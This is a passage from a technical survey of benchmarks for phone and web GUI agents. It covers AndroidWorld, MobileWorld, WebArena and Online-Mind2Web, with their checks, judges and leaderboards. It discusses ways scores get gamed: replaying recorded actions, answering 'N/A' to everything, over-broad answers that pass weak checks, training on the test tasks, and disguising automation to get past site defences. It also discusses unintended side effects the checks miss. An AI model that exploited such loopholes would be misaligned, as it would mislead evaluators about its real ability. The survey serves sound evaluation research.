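The paid service makes a test more stable, but it also makes the score depend on how well the service gets past a site's defences. The same is true of the disguise in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, which uses phones with their own SIM cards and software that imitates the acceleration of a human finger so that apps don't recognise the taps as automated. A score obtained this way is little evidence of how well an agent would perform if it openly identified itself as a program, or of what site owners would permit.

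### Separating the agent's failures from the environment's

Excluding aborted tasks requires a way to recognise them. Yang and colleagues record why each attempt ended, with separate labels for a finished task, the step limit, badly formatted output, a browser error and a site that never opened. They retry the opening page several times before the agent begins. During training, the system can leave out attempts that fail because of the infrastructure, and can blacklist sites that repeatedly fail to open.

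The vivo system traces failures to their causes to improve its training data. If an app or page is inaccessible, the system marks the route to it as "temporarily unreachable", stops writing tasks that need it and looks for another route. The word "temporarily" matters because a block may end. A benchmark that permanently deleted every blocked task would slowly lose the sites with the strictest defences.

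The same system's developers trained its agent to handle some interruptions, using about 5,000 examples of 14 kinds, such as captchas, expired logins and payment checks. The agent learns to close advertisements but to stop and return control to the user when a person has to act. An agent that stops at a captcha hasn't completed the task, but it has behaved better than one that keeps tapping until it reaches the step limit. A success rate counts both as failures, and excluding the task also hides the difference.

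Many failures have more than one cause. Costco's site did not accept the Enter key, but the agent might have been able to tap the search button instead. Bai and colleagues describe the error as one the agent can't remove, but they don't report testing the button. Slow pages are a similar case, because Hi-Agent had no wait action but the browser agent in *OpenWebRL* has one. Calling these failures environmental makes an agent look better by excusing errors that a more resourceful agent might have avoided.

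### How excluding failures can bias a score

Removing aborted tasks may leave a set that is easier than the full one, because sites with strict defences may also have more complicated pages. Removal would be harmless if the aborted tasks were a random sample and affected every agent equally.

A more serious bias arises when an agent's behaviour affects how often its tasks are aborted. An agent that wanders around a site for longer, or taps the same button repeatedly, has more chances to trigger a captcha or lose its connection. Some attempts it would have failed then drop out of the score. The table shows an invented example with 100 tasks.

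| | Completed | Failed | Aborted | Success rate, all tasks | Success rate without aborted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 67% |
| Agent 2 | 54 | 16 | 30 | 54% | 77% |

Agent 2 completes fewer tasks but scores 10 points higher once the aborted ones are gone. Publishing the number of aborted tasks would reveal the problem. If S is the number of completed tasks, A the number aborted and N the total, the success rate without any interruptions would lie between

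S/N and (S + A)/N

provided that the interruptions only prevented successes and did not cause any. The range is 60–70% for agent 1 and 54–84% for agent 2, so the data do not show which is better. Comparing the agents only on tasks that neither aborted would at least give them the same tasks, but agent 2 could still benefit if its aborted attempts were mostly ones it would have failed.

Reviewing only failed attempts can also bias the score upward. The reviewer can remove failures caused by blocked pages but will never find a success that the judge should have rejected. Repeating failed attempts until the site works can also raise the score, because the agent gets another chance at tasks it may have failed through its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues avoid this by retrying the opening page before the agent starts.

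Researchers could make exclusions fairer by choosing which tasks to drop without looking at the agents' results. A simple program could try to open each site and submit a search just before and after the test, and researchers could drop a task for every agent if the check failed. This would have caught Costco's problem with the Enter key, though it would miss blocks that a site imposes only after many visits. Researchers should still give the dates of the test and report the success rate over all tasks next to the adjusted one, because an agent that can't get into a site like Newegg still fails to do what the user asked.

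## Checking success in the state of the phone or app

A benchmark that runs its own copies of apps avoids blocked websites, and its code can check the result in the apps' data instead of relying on a judge model. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) does this for 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. It has since become a standard live test for phone agents, and the top score has risen from 30.6% to 100%.

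### One task from start to finish

One of the tasks has the template "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". A run goes as follows:

1. The program draws a phone number and a message at random and inserts them into the instruction.
2. It sets the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 and empties the message database.
3. The agent operates the phone until it declares the task finished or reaches the limit of 12 steps.
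4. The program reads the message database and looks for a message with that number and that text.
5. It empties the database again for the next task.

The random draws depend on a seed, so using the same seed repeats them. A new seed gives the agent a different number and message, and the check still works because it uses the same two values as the instruction.

Other tasks need more preparation. Before asking the agent to delete certain calendar events, the program adds those events along with others that should stay. Before asking what is on the calendar for a given date, it adds the events that make up the answer and keeps all others off that date, so there is only one right answer.

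Most checks read a database, a file or a system setting. A few tasks, such as setting a timer without starting it, leave no record there, so the check reads the elements on the screen instead. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), which tests agents on the same tasks in alternative apps, calls these two kinds of check "durable-state" and "UI-state". Screen checks are more fragile, because they find nothing if an agent sets the timer correctly and then returns to the home screen.

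This works because the apps are open-source or part of Android, need no login, and store their data on the phone. Rawles and colleagues also kept every app at a fixed version, so an agent tested in 2026 gets the same screens as one tested in 2024.

### What the final state doesn't show

A check can find the requested result and still miss damage elsewhere. For a task that adds a record r, let D be the app's data before the run and D′ the data afterwards. The simplest check tests only whether the record is there:

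r ∈ D′

A check that also rules out unwanted changes tests

D′ = D ∪ {r}

Under the code that Rawles and colleagues print for the text-message task, an agent that sent the message to the right person and to three other people would pass. For deletions, their simplified code checks only that the target is gone, so an agent that emptied the whole calendar would also pass. The released code may be stricter, since the program adds other events that the agent should leave alone.

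*MobileGym*, which runs simulated apps, detects side effects by comparing the entire state before and after each run. Across nine models, the rate of unintended changes ranged from 4.7% to 14.5% and did not consistently fall as models became more capable. Among specialised open-weight agents with similar success rates (12.9–15.4%), it ranged from 7.6% to 14.1%, a difference that would matter to users but is hardly visible in the success rates.

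Comparing the entire state is harder with real apps, because they also change data on their own, for example by updating a timestamp. The benchmark's developers have to decide which changes to ignore.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes a way to find weak checks without waiting for an agent to exploit them. The researchers edit the benchmark's own reference actions, for instance by leaving out the last change, repeating it or filling in a field the task did not mention. If the benchmark still accepts the run and an independent check confirms that the result is wrong, they have found a false positive. The method covers AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code, and WorkArena, a set of tasks in business software, but could also be applied to phone benchmarks.

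It is also hard to tell from the final state how the agent produced it. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a command line on the phone but no screenshots or element trees. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld tasks this way. People working with a language model found command-line solutions for 103 of the 116 tasks, and these took 3.7 steps on average. To delete a video, for example, an agent can list the folder, remove the file and list the folder again.

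The user gets the same result, so this isn't necessarily cheating. But it means a high AndroidWorld score alone does not show that an agent can operate a screen.

An agent may not even need to see the screen to complete tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that replays actions recorded from a leading model's successful runs, without looking at the screen. On MobileWorld, a newer phone benchmark, the script completed 41.5% of tasks, compared with 32.7% for the model itself.

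The script can beat its source because it needs only one success per task. If the model completes a task with probability p and gets k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success to record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5 and k = 3, that is 88%. If the task always starts from the same state and the apps respond identically, the recorded actions will work every time. The same researchers' DigiWorld benchmark varies the data, the visual design and the starting screen. The script completed 6.9% of tasks on DigiWorld, while the model completed 45.7%.

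AndroidWorld's random parameters offer some protection against replayed actions when the seed changes, because a replayed text message would then contain the wrong words. Rawles and colleagues used seed 30 for their main results, and a developer who keeps testing on that seed gets the same phone numbers and messages each time.

### Checks that reject correct results

Six volunteers who tried the AndroidWorld tasks during development helped find more than 30 bugs, which the researchers fixed. Some faults evidently remained, because *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) scored agents with both the official checks and a corrected version.

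The agent mobile-use, described in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, has passed the unmodified check for every task at least once, so the faulty checks for those five tasks must accept some correct end states and reject others. An agent's score therefore depends partly on which correct end state it happens to produce. If the faulty checks rejected every correct run, no agent could score above 95.7%.

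Ambiguous wording causes similar problems. One task asks for the first calendar event after a given time, and the expected answer can be an event that starts at exactly that time. The mobile-use developers gave their agent a general rule to include items that fall exactly on the boundary unless the instruction says "strictly". The rule matches the benchmark's check, but someone who asks for the first event after three o'clock may well want to exclude one that starts at three.

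Randomly generated tasks can also be impossible, or already complete at the start. D'Oro and colleagues rate AndroidWorld as only partly protected against these problems, because its set-up code provides some safeguards but no automatic process checks every version of every task.

It is unclear how much these faults lower scores overall. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failures on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% should not have counted against the agent. In 10.7% of the failures, the check had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. If the same rate held for AndroidWorld, an agent that scored 80% should have scored about 83%. AndroidWorld's rate could easily be different, though, because the audit included benchmarks that depend on live websites.

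### From 30.6% to 100%

The best agent that Rawles and colleagues tested in 2024 was their own M3A, running GPT-4 Turbo. It used a list of the elements on the screen to choose an action, then compared the screens before and after the action and wrote a short summary. M3A completed 30.6% of the tasks, and a web agent adapted for Android completed 15.5%.

M3A's score varied noticeably across three seeds (27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%). In one task, the agent had to enter an expense and choose its category. It could succeed when the category, such as "Housing", was already visible, but consistently failed when it had to scroll sideways to one such as "Food".

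Since then, developers have submitted their own results to a public leaderboard, which carries a warning that nobody verifies them. In a copy from March 2026, the top entry was AGI-0 with 97.4%. According to the leaderboard's notes, the developers of mobile-use had labelled some episodes as successful although they contained wrong actions, and later corrected at least one of these labels. The notes also show that another agent, V-Droid, had been trained on AndroidWorld's own apps and tasks.

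*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reports that by 9 November 2026, five agents were listed at 100%, each from a single run. The 100% for one of them, AGI-0, appears only in a note on the leaderboard, which also says that its models were trained on AndroidWorld tasks. Google's Artemis followed at 99.1%.

The 100% in the title of the mobile-use paper is a different measure. The researchers ran the final version of their agent three times, with seeds that they had not used in development, and reported three figures:

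| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed in at least one of three runs | 100.0% |
| Average success rate per run | 98.0% |
| Tasks completed in all three runs | 94.0% |

The 98.0% is the figure to compare with other agents' single runs. It is also better evidence than a single run at 100%, because the researchers chose the seeds in advance and froze the agent before the test. For a user who repeats a task every day, the 94.0% may be the most relevant, since it counts the seven tasks on which the agent sometimes failed as failures.

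New seeds change only the details of a task, such as phone numbers, dates and file names. The researchers improved the agent over 27 rounds of development on the same 116 templates, so their result shows only that it handles new details in familiar kinds of task.

### Beating the human baseline

The human baseline of 80.0% comes from two software engineers who used an emulator and had one attempt per task. Most of their errors were misreadings of the instruction or small slips, such as typing the wrong file extension. Others occurred because they had not used the app before.

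An agent that scores above 80% therefore makes fewer mistakes on these tasks than the two engineers did when they saw them for the first time. That doesn't mean the agent is better with a phone than people are. The engineers could not learn from the results of the checks, whereas the developers of mobile-use could adjust their agent after each round. The special rules they disclose include one for file names with an extension, the kind of detail the engineers had got wrong. With the same feedback over many rounds, the engineers would probably have scored close to 100% too.

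The agents also had more steps or time to correct their mistakes. AndroidWorld's step limits range from 10 to 120, about twice what a person needs. The final version of mobile-use could spend up to an hour on a task, and an earlier version could take up to 400 steps.

Results on a less familiar test support this cautious reading. Rawles and colleagues adapted the toy web pages of MiniWoB++ for Android, and people completed all 62 of the short tasks used for comparison. The mobile-use team did not use these pages during development. The agent's first version completed 70.2% of the tasks, and its final version, which scored 98% on AndroidWorld, completed about 78%.

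### Model, scaffold and screen access in one ranking

Each entry on the leaderboard combines a model with a scaffold, the program around the model that plans, remembers earlier steps and carries out actions. Some scaffolds call several models at each step. Mobile-use, for example, has five agents with separate roles, such as making the plan and deciding on the next action. The best entry that makes only one model call per step scores 80.2%.

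Experiments that change only the scaffold or only the model show that both matter a lot. Zhang ran several scaffolds with the same main model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 348 task instances. Each run could take up to 100 actions and 30 minutes. Zhang scored each run with corrected checks, then rescored it with the official checks, this time counting only successes within AndroidWorld's own limits.

| Scaffold | Official limits and checks | Longer limits, corrected checks |
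|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld PE | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| mobile-use | 77.6 | 92.8 |
| M3A, from 2024 | 79.3 | 88.8 |
| ScopeAct | 81.0 | 96.3 |

(The 88.8 for M3A follows from its results at each difficulty level.)

With GPT-4 Turbo, M3A had completed 25.4% or 30.6% of the tasks, depending on its input. Using a newer model in the same scaffold therefore raised the success rate by about 50 points. Under the official limits, the newest scaffold beat the one from 2024 by less than two points, well within the margin of error.

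The limits matter more than the choice among these scaffolds. MobileWorld PE gains 28 points from the longer limits and corrected checks, which moves it from last place to third. The official column is a little unfair to agents that take time to verify their work, because Zhang applied the shorter limit after the runs, so the agents did not know about it. Still, a ranking that mixes entries with different limits can reverse the order of two agents.

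The scaffold matters more in other experiments. In the first version of mobile-use, replacing the five agents and their supporting mechanisms with a single model call lowered the success rate from 79.4% to 41.7% on 90 of the tasks. Giving the deciding role to a much smaller model had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 10.0%, but giving all the other roles to the smaller model made no clear difference.

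Results for the same model can differ widely, as they do for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, measured 69.8% when the model could use only the screen, 74.4% when it could also use a command line, and 77.3% when it had ready-made functions that read and changed the apps' data directly. The developer Midscene reports 93.1% on the first attempt with the same model on its website. Midscene used its own scaffold but also applied "stability fixes" to AndroidWorld, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

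The ranking also partly reflects agents' access to the element tree. In 2024, adding screenshots to the tree lowered M3A's score from 30.6% to 25.4% with GPT-4 Turbo but raised it from 19.4% to 22.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. AndroidWorld suits agents that read the tree. Zhang found that 82.6% of 14,823 actions by seven agents could be built directly from the tree and the phone's standard buttons. Another 11.1% involved entering or editing text, and 6.3% were taps or drags on something that the tree did not list. Commercial apps often have poorer trees, so outside AndroidWorld, performance may drop more for an agent that depends on the tree than for one that works from screenshots.

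A useful comparison would change only the scaffold or only the model, and keep the limits and permitted input the same. The leaderboard doesn't control for these differences, so it is best read as a record of what developers have achieved with whatever setup they chose.

### Longer tasks in MobileWorld

MobileWorld uses state checks like AndroidWorld's but has harder tasks. Gu and colleagues ran the same agents on AndroidWorld and on the 117 MobileWorld tasks where code can check the outcome on the device or its servers. The last column is a rough prediction, explained below, of the MobileWorld score.

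| Agent | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | Predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 (command line) | 71.8 | 51.9 | 53 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.3 | 43.2 | 49 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 68.1 | 26.3 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.8 | 13.3 | 34 |

GUI-Owl and MAI-UI are almost tied on AndroidWorld but 17 points apart on MobileWorld. Agents with similar AndroidWorld scores can therefore have very different abilities.

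Length is one likely cause of the lower scores. MobileWorld tasks take 27.8 steps on average and AndroidWorld tasks 14.3. If every step were equally likely to succeed in both benchmarks, and one error ruined the task, an agent with success rate s on AndroidWorld would achieve

s^(27.8/14.3) ≈ s^1.94

on MobileWorld. The predictions come close for Claude Code and GUI-Owl, but MAI-UI and Qwen3-VL score about 21 points lower than predicted. The formula ignores recovery from errors and the variation in length between tasks, so it can only suggest that something besides length hurt those two agents.

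Moving between apps is a plausible candidate. About 62% of MobileWorld tasks involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. An agent might have to find a delivery date in a shop's app and then send it to a colleague, which requires remembering the date once it is no longer on the screen. MobileWorld also includes shopping, workplace chat and social media apps that exchange data with a server, whereas AndroidWorld's apps mostly keep their data on the phone.

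Familiarity may also contribute, since developers have been able to practise on AndroidWorld since 2024 and some have trained on its tasks. These explanations are hard to separate because MobileWorld changed the task length, the apps and the number of apps per task at once. Testing agents on MobileWorld tasks of the same length, with and without switching between apps, would help.

Claude Code's smaller drop should be interpreted with some caution, because the command-line tools that Gu and colleagues built for MobileWorld include direct access to the servers' databases, which an ordinary phone user doesn't have.

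The drop has become much smaller for the newest agents. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI team, gives MobileWorld scores of 82.1% for the successor to MAI-UI, 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. MobileWorld still separates these agents better than AndroidWorld, where several have no room left to improve. But the replay experiment shows that MobileWorld's fixed starting states make it easier to score highly by memorising actions.

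### Commercial apps that hide their data

AndroidWorld's checks depend on reading an app's database. Outside researchers can't do that with WhatsApp, Uber Eats or Amazon, whose data sits on company servers. Many commercial apps also detect emulators and don't run properly on them, as the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes. Three benchmarks from 2026 deal with these problems in different ways.

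*AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains partial rebuilds of 17 popular apps, nine Chinese and eight English. Developers specified each app's data, pages and tasks and supplied screenshots. A coding agent wrote the app, and people then ran it and corrected its errors. Because the researchers control the data, they can reset it before each run and check the result with code. Each of the 557 tasks requires a change in the app (such as sending a message), an answer (such as a price), or both.

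The best of 19 agents, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.3% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at most four tasks behind, which is too small a gap to rank the top four. Opus 4.7 completed 59% of the tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, but only 28% of those that take at least eleven.

There were 159 tasks (28.6%) that no agent completed. These may be hard, or some may have faulty instructions or checks, as a few AndroidWorld tasks did. The surprisingly high failure rate on short tasks is a reason to investigate, and people's scores on the same tasks would help to distinguish hard tasks from faulty ones.

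A simulated app is also easier than the real one in some ways. Feng and colleagues reproduced the pages that the tasks need and left out advertisements, personal recommendations and changing content. This makes the results repeatable, but an agent's score doesn't measure how well it would handle what was left out.

Xiaomi's benchmark, RealMobile, runs live apps on real phones with real accounts. Its tasks come from real users' requests and include abnormal pages, such as expired logins and permission prompts. It divides each task into sub-goals. For an order of two coffees, these might be finding the right shop, adding the right drink, setting the quantity to two and reaching the payment page.

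Partial credit shows how far an agent got, which is useful when few agents finish a task. But an average of partial credit can hide how many tasks the agent finished. An agent that completes half its tasks and makes no progress on the others would average 50%, and so would one that gets halfway through every task and finishes none, though the first is far more useful. A benchmark with sub-goals should therefore also report the share of tasks completed.

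Xiaomi-GUI-0, the company's own agent, has a success rate of 72.0% on RealMobile and 78.9% on AndroidWorld. The seven-point gap is small considering the conditions on real phones, but Xiaomi trained the agent on the same kind of phones and live apps, so an agent without that training might show a larger drop. Staff also log in to the accounts before a phone joins the pool and can repair expired logins remotely, so the agent avoids some problems that an ordinary user would have.

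MobileWorld-Real, from Alibaba's MAI-UI team, also uses live apps on real phones. It has more than 400 tasks in over 100 apps. Its automatic judge, AutoJudge, lets it cover many apps without access to their data, but is prone to the errors of judge models discussed earlier.

Qwen-UI-Agent scores 92.2% on MobileWorld-Real, followed by Seed 2.1 Pro at 88.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.7%. The lead over Seed 2.1 Pro is about 14 tasks in 400. A judge slightly more lenient towards one agent's way of working could produce a lead that size. Alibaba's team also used its real phones both to train and to test Qwen-UI-Agent, an advantage the other models did not have.

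| Benchmark | Apps | How it decides success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppSim-Bench | 17 simulated apps | Code checks the data or the answer | 50.3% |
| RealMobile | Live apps on real phones | Sub-goals for each task | 72.0% |
| MobileWorld-Real | Over 100 live apps on real phones | Automatic judge | 92.2% |

The simulated benchmark has the lowest scores, although one might expect real apps to be harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 49.6% on AppSim-Bench but 86.2% on MobileWorld-Real. One reason may be that a third of the AppSim-Bench tasks require counting, arithmetic or comparing numbers. Feng and colleagues also used a simple scaffold adapted from M3A, and AutoJudge may accept some runs that an exact check would reject. Measuring how much each of these contributes would require running the same tasks in both a simulated and a live app.

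Such a test would be practical for a small set of tasks. Researchers could run an agent on a simulated shop and on the real one, and have people check the live results in the order history. If the simulated and live scores agreed across several agents, the cheaper and more repeatable simulation could replace the live app for those tasks.

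## Benchmarks for agents that use a web browser

Researchers test browser agents on recorded pages, on self-hosted copies of websites, and on live public sites. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings, and one of its tasks, for the website of the department store Macy's, is "Search for boys' infant pajamas below $40". *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reuses this task in a live benchmark called Online-Mind2Web. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a self-hosted shop built for the benchmark, so a tester would have to write an equivalent task for that shop.

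| | Recorded pages (Mind2Web) | Hosted copies (WebArena) | Live sites (Online-Mind2Web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Saved pages from Macy's | A shop on the tester's server | Macy's as it is that day |
| What is fixed | Every page and the order of pages | The software and the starting data | The instruction and the starting address |
| What can change | Nothing | Carts, orders and posts, until the next reset | Products, prices, layout and access |
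| How success is decided | Every action matches the recording | Code checks the answer, page or database | People or a judge model review the run |

### Recorded pages

Paid workers proposed and demonstrated Mind2Web's 2,350 tasks on 137 popular websites. A task takes 7.3 actions on average, and each action consists of an element on the page and an operation (click, type or select an option). In one task, involving pajamas, the agent receives the code of a saved Macy's page and has to pick the right element. Pages in the dataset contain 1,135 elements on average.

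A step counts as right only if both the element and the operation match the worker's, and a task counts as complete only if every step is right. The agent with the best step score in 2023 got 52.0% of steps right and completed 5.2% of tasks on websites included in its training data. On new websites, it got 38.9% of steps right.

Like other tests on recordings, Mind2Web rejects valid alternative routes, such as searching for the pajamas when the worker used the menus. Deng and colleagues accept equivalent elements on the same page, but *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that the scoring still rejected elements that did the same thing and were nested deeper in the page's code. The scoring also required agents to type into a field immediately, whereas ScribeAgent clicks the field first. Such rejections may help explain the web agent's rise from 12% to 36% in live testing, mentioned earlier.

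Recordings also go out of date. Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded routes. The saved pages still work, so an agent can score well on versions of websites that no longer exist.

### Hosted copies

Zhou and colleagues host a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site, a store-management system, a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Scripts reset them all to the same starting state before a test. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates and include "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating". For a task about pajamas, the tester could look up the right products in the shop's database in advance, and the agent could reach them by any route.

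For tasks that involve answering a question, the code either requires an exact match with the stored answer, checks for certain words, or uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. For other tasks, the code finds the relevant page or database entry and checks it for the required content.

These rules can accept a wrong result or reject a correct one. One task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number, and the code checks only that the answer contains them. An agent that listed every customer's name and email address would pass. Another task requires the final web address to match a stored one exactly, so an agent that reached the same list with an extra sorting option in the address would fail.

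Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right response is "N/A". The published success rates imply that there are 36 such tasks, so an agent that always answered "N/A" would score 4.4%. In the 2023 test, the weakest language model scored 5.05% and the best agent, which used GPT-4, scored 14.41%. When Zhou and colleagues told the GPT-4 agent to stop if a task seemed impossible, it recognised more of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 54.9% of the feasible ones, and its score fell to 11.70%.

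Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 WebArena tasks. Half of their failures came from misreading the instruction, leaving out part of the answer or not finishing the task, so their failure rate overstates the share of impossible tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) cites the students' completion rate as evidence that many WebArena tasks are impossible, and instead uses WebArena-Lite, a quality-controlled set of 165 tasks.

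### Audits of WebArena's checks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for a sound benchmark and a checklist based on them. The first, task validity, means that an agent succeeds if and only if it has the ability being tested. An agent that answers "N/A" to everything exploits a gap in task validity. The second, outcome validity, means that the benchmark reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. Listing every customer exploits a gap in this condition.

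Expert labels from AgentRewardBench, the test of web judges described earlier, show how far WebArena's checks fall short on outcome validity. Xue and colleagues reprint the resulting success rates, in percent.

| Agent's model | Experts | WebArena's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 |

The checks had a precision of 79.0% and a recall of 53.8%. These figures and the table are consistent with a sample of 310 episodes, 119 of which the experts considered successful. The checks accepted 64 of those successes, rejected the other 55, and accepted 17 failures, so there were about three times as many wrongly rejected successes as wrongly accepted failures. Some of the 55 may have been real failures, since a later review found mistakes in the experts' labels.

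The errors also affected the agents unequally. The checks lowered Claude's score by 24 points and Qwen's by only four, so adding the same number to every score would not correct the errors. The experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen and the checks reversed that order, but with about 78 episodes per agent, the reversal could be due to chance.

WebArena Verified, released by the software company ServiceNow, is a repaired version of WebArena. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), which uses it, the release keeps the original setting but has audited tasks and reference answers, numbered versions of the data, and deterministic checks. Deterministic checks always give the same verdict on the same result, while a comparison by GPT-4 may not. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. To measure the effect of the repairs, researchers would need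 to score the same runs with both sets of checks.

### Why early live scores were too high

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) moved testing to 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. They took some tasks from Mind2Web, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more, and checked by hand that the websites contained the answers. One task is to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PS4 on Amazon. The agent in the paper's example answered "$30.99", but the price could be different a month later. He and colleagues considered the answer stable, even in the short term, for only 22.3% of the 643 tasks.

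People judged the runs, and He and colleagues also tested GPT-4V as a judge. Its verdicts, based on the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, matched the human verdicts 85.3% of the time. The agent that He and colleagues built completed 59.1% of the tasks. Within about a year, developers were reporting scores close to 90% on the benchmark.

Xue and colleagues found that many WebVoyager tasks hardly required using a website. They built a simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51 of 100 randomly chosen tasks.

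The judge was a separate problem because it accepted false claims in the agents' answers. When asked for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, the agent Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and California as if they were nearby. WebVoyager's judging method, using GPT-4o, agreed with people only 73.9% of the time on the new tasks that Xue and colleagues collected. Browser Use's reported score was inaccurate because the judge accepted false answers, and even an accurate high score could have been uninformative because the tasks were easy.

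### Online-Mind2Web and its judge

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Xue and colleagues kept 167 Mind2Web tasks, rewrote 24 others, took 34 from an earlier live version and wrote 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks, tasks that no longer worked, and sites protected by captchas. The 83 easy tasks take a person at most five steps, the 143 medium tasks take six to ten, and the 74 hard tasks take more than ten.

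The researchers plan to replace expired tasks with ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but tasks with the same number of steps can still differ in difficulty, so a reported score should include the version or date of the task list.

People reviewed all 300 runs by each of six agents. The researchers also tested WebJudge, a judge that works in three steps:

1. A model lists the requirements stated in the instruction. For the pajamas task, these would be the type of product and the price limit.
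2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. It decides whether the run succeeded, using the instruction, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions.

WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer, so a false claim there cannot affect its verdict. Its rules are strict about filters. On the pajamas task, an agent that set the price filter to "below $25" would fail because the filter would hide suitable products. Typing "boys' infant pajamas below $40" into the search box would normally fail too, since the results might include more expensive pajamas.

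The table shows success rates according to people and to WebJudge running on OpenAI's o4-mini, and how often the two agreed, all in percent.

| Agent | People | WebJudge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | 85.3 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 27.0 | 86.3 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 82.3 |
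| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 83.7 |

Four of the agents completed only about 30% of the tasks. The simple search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. The four agents were not far ahead of it, although they were told not to use Google. Operator's lead may be partly due to longer runs. Its attempts often exceeded 100 screenshots, while SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use had to stop after 25 steps.

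WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time on average. A judge that always answered "failure" would have reached 61%. The judge from Pan and colleagues, which sees only the last screenshot, reached 79.5% with the same model. A version of WebJudge that uses a small trained model to select the screenshots reached 87.0%. WebJudge with o4-mini underestimated all six success rates, by 3.8 points on average and by nine for Claude Computer Use 3.7.

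### Online-Mind2Web scores in 2026

Scores have risen sharply since then. Browser Use's cloud agent leads Steel.dev's ranking with 97.0%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5%. The top score was unchanged in the July 2026 list. Browser Use evaluated its agent with its own judge, and OpenAI used a different one, so the four-point lead is weak evidence that Browser Use's agent is better.

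The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. The company Yutori had people and WebJudge score the same agents. The human judges found that Claude 4.0 completed 61.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 completed 55.0%, while WebJudge's scores were 47.7% and 59.3%. Yutori's own agent, Navigator, scored 78.7% with the human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge.

The official leaderboard, run by Ohio State University's NLP group, lists human and automatic scores separately. Agents must start from the specified website, and automatic scores must come from WebJudge with o4-mini. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists a price of $3,500 for human review of all 300 runs, which a company can afford but is expensive for routine testing.

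### Harder shopping tasks in DeepShop

The hardest tasks in the processed Web Shopping set end with selecting the first search result, whatever it is. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepShop*, wrote tasks in which the agent has to find a product that meets several conditions. They started with 50 shopping queries from two live benchmarks and had GPT-4o write another 50 for different kinds of product. Over five rounds, GPT-4o then added one condition at a time to each query:

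- An attribute describes the product, such as its brand, colour or price range.
- A filter uses an option on the website, such as a minimum customer rating or free delivery.
- A sorting preference asks for the first product in some order, such as the cheapest.

In this style, the pajamas task might become a request for the cheapest cotton pajamas under $40 with free delivery and a rating of at least 4.5 stars. The final benchmark has 150 queries, 30 from each of five product categories. People checked and corrected the queries.

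GPT-4o judges attributes, filters and sorting separately. The task succeeds only if the agent meets every kind of condition in the query. The table shows success rates in percent.

| System | Attributes | Filters | Sorting | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Google Search | 7.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Agent-E | 12.7 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| SeeAct | 52.0 | 22.4 | 20.5 | 10.7 |
| WebVoyager | 40.7 | 38.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 |
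| Browser Use | 36.0 | 34.3 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
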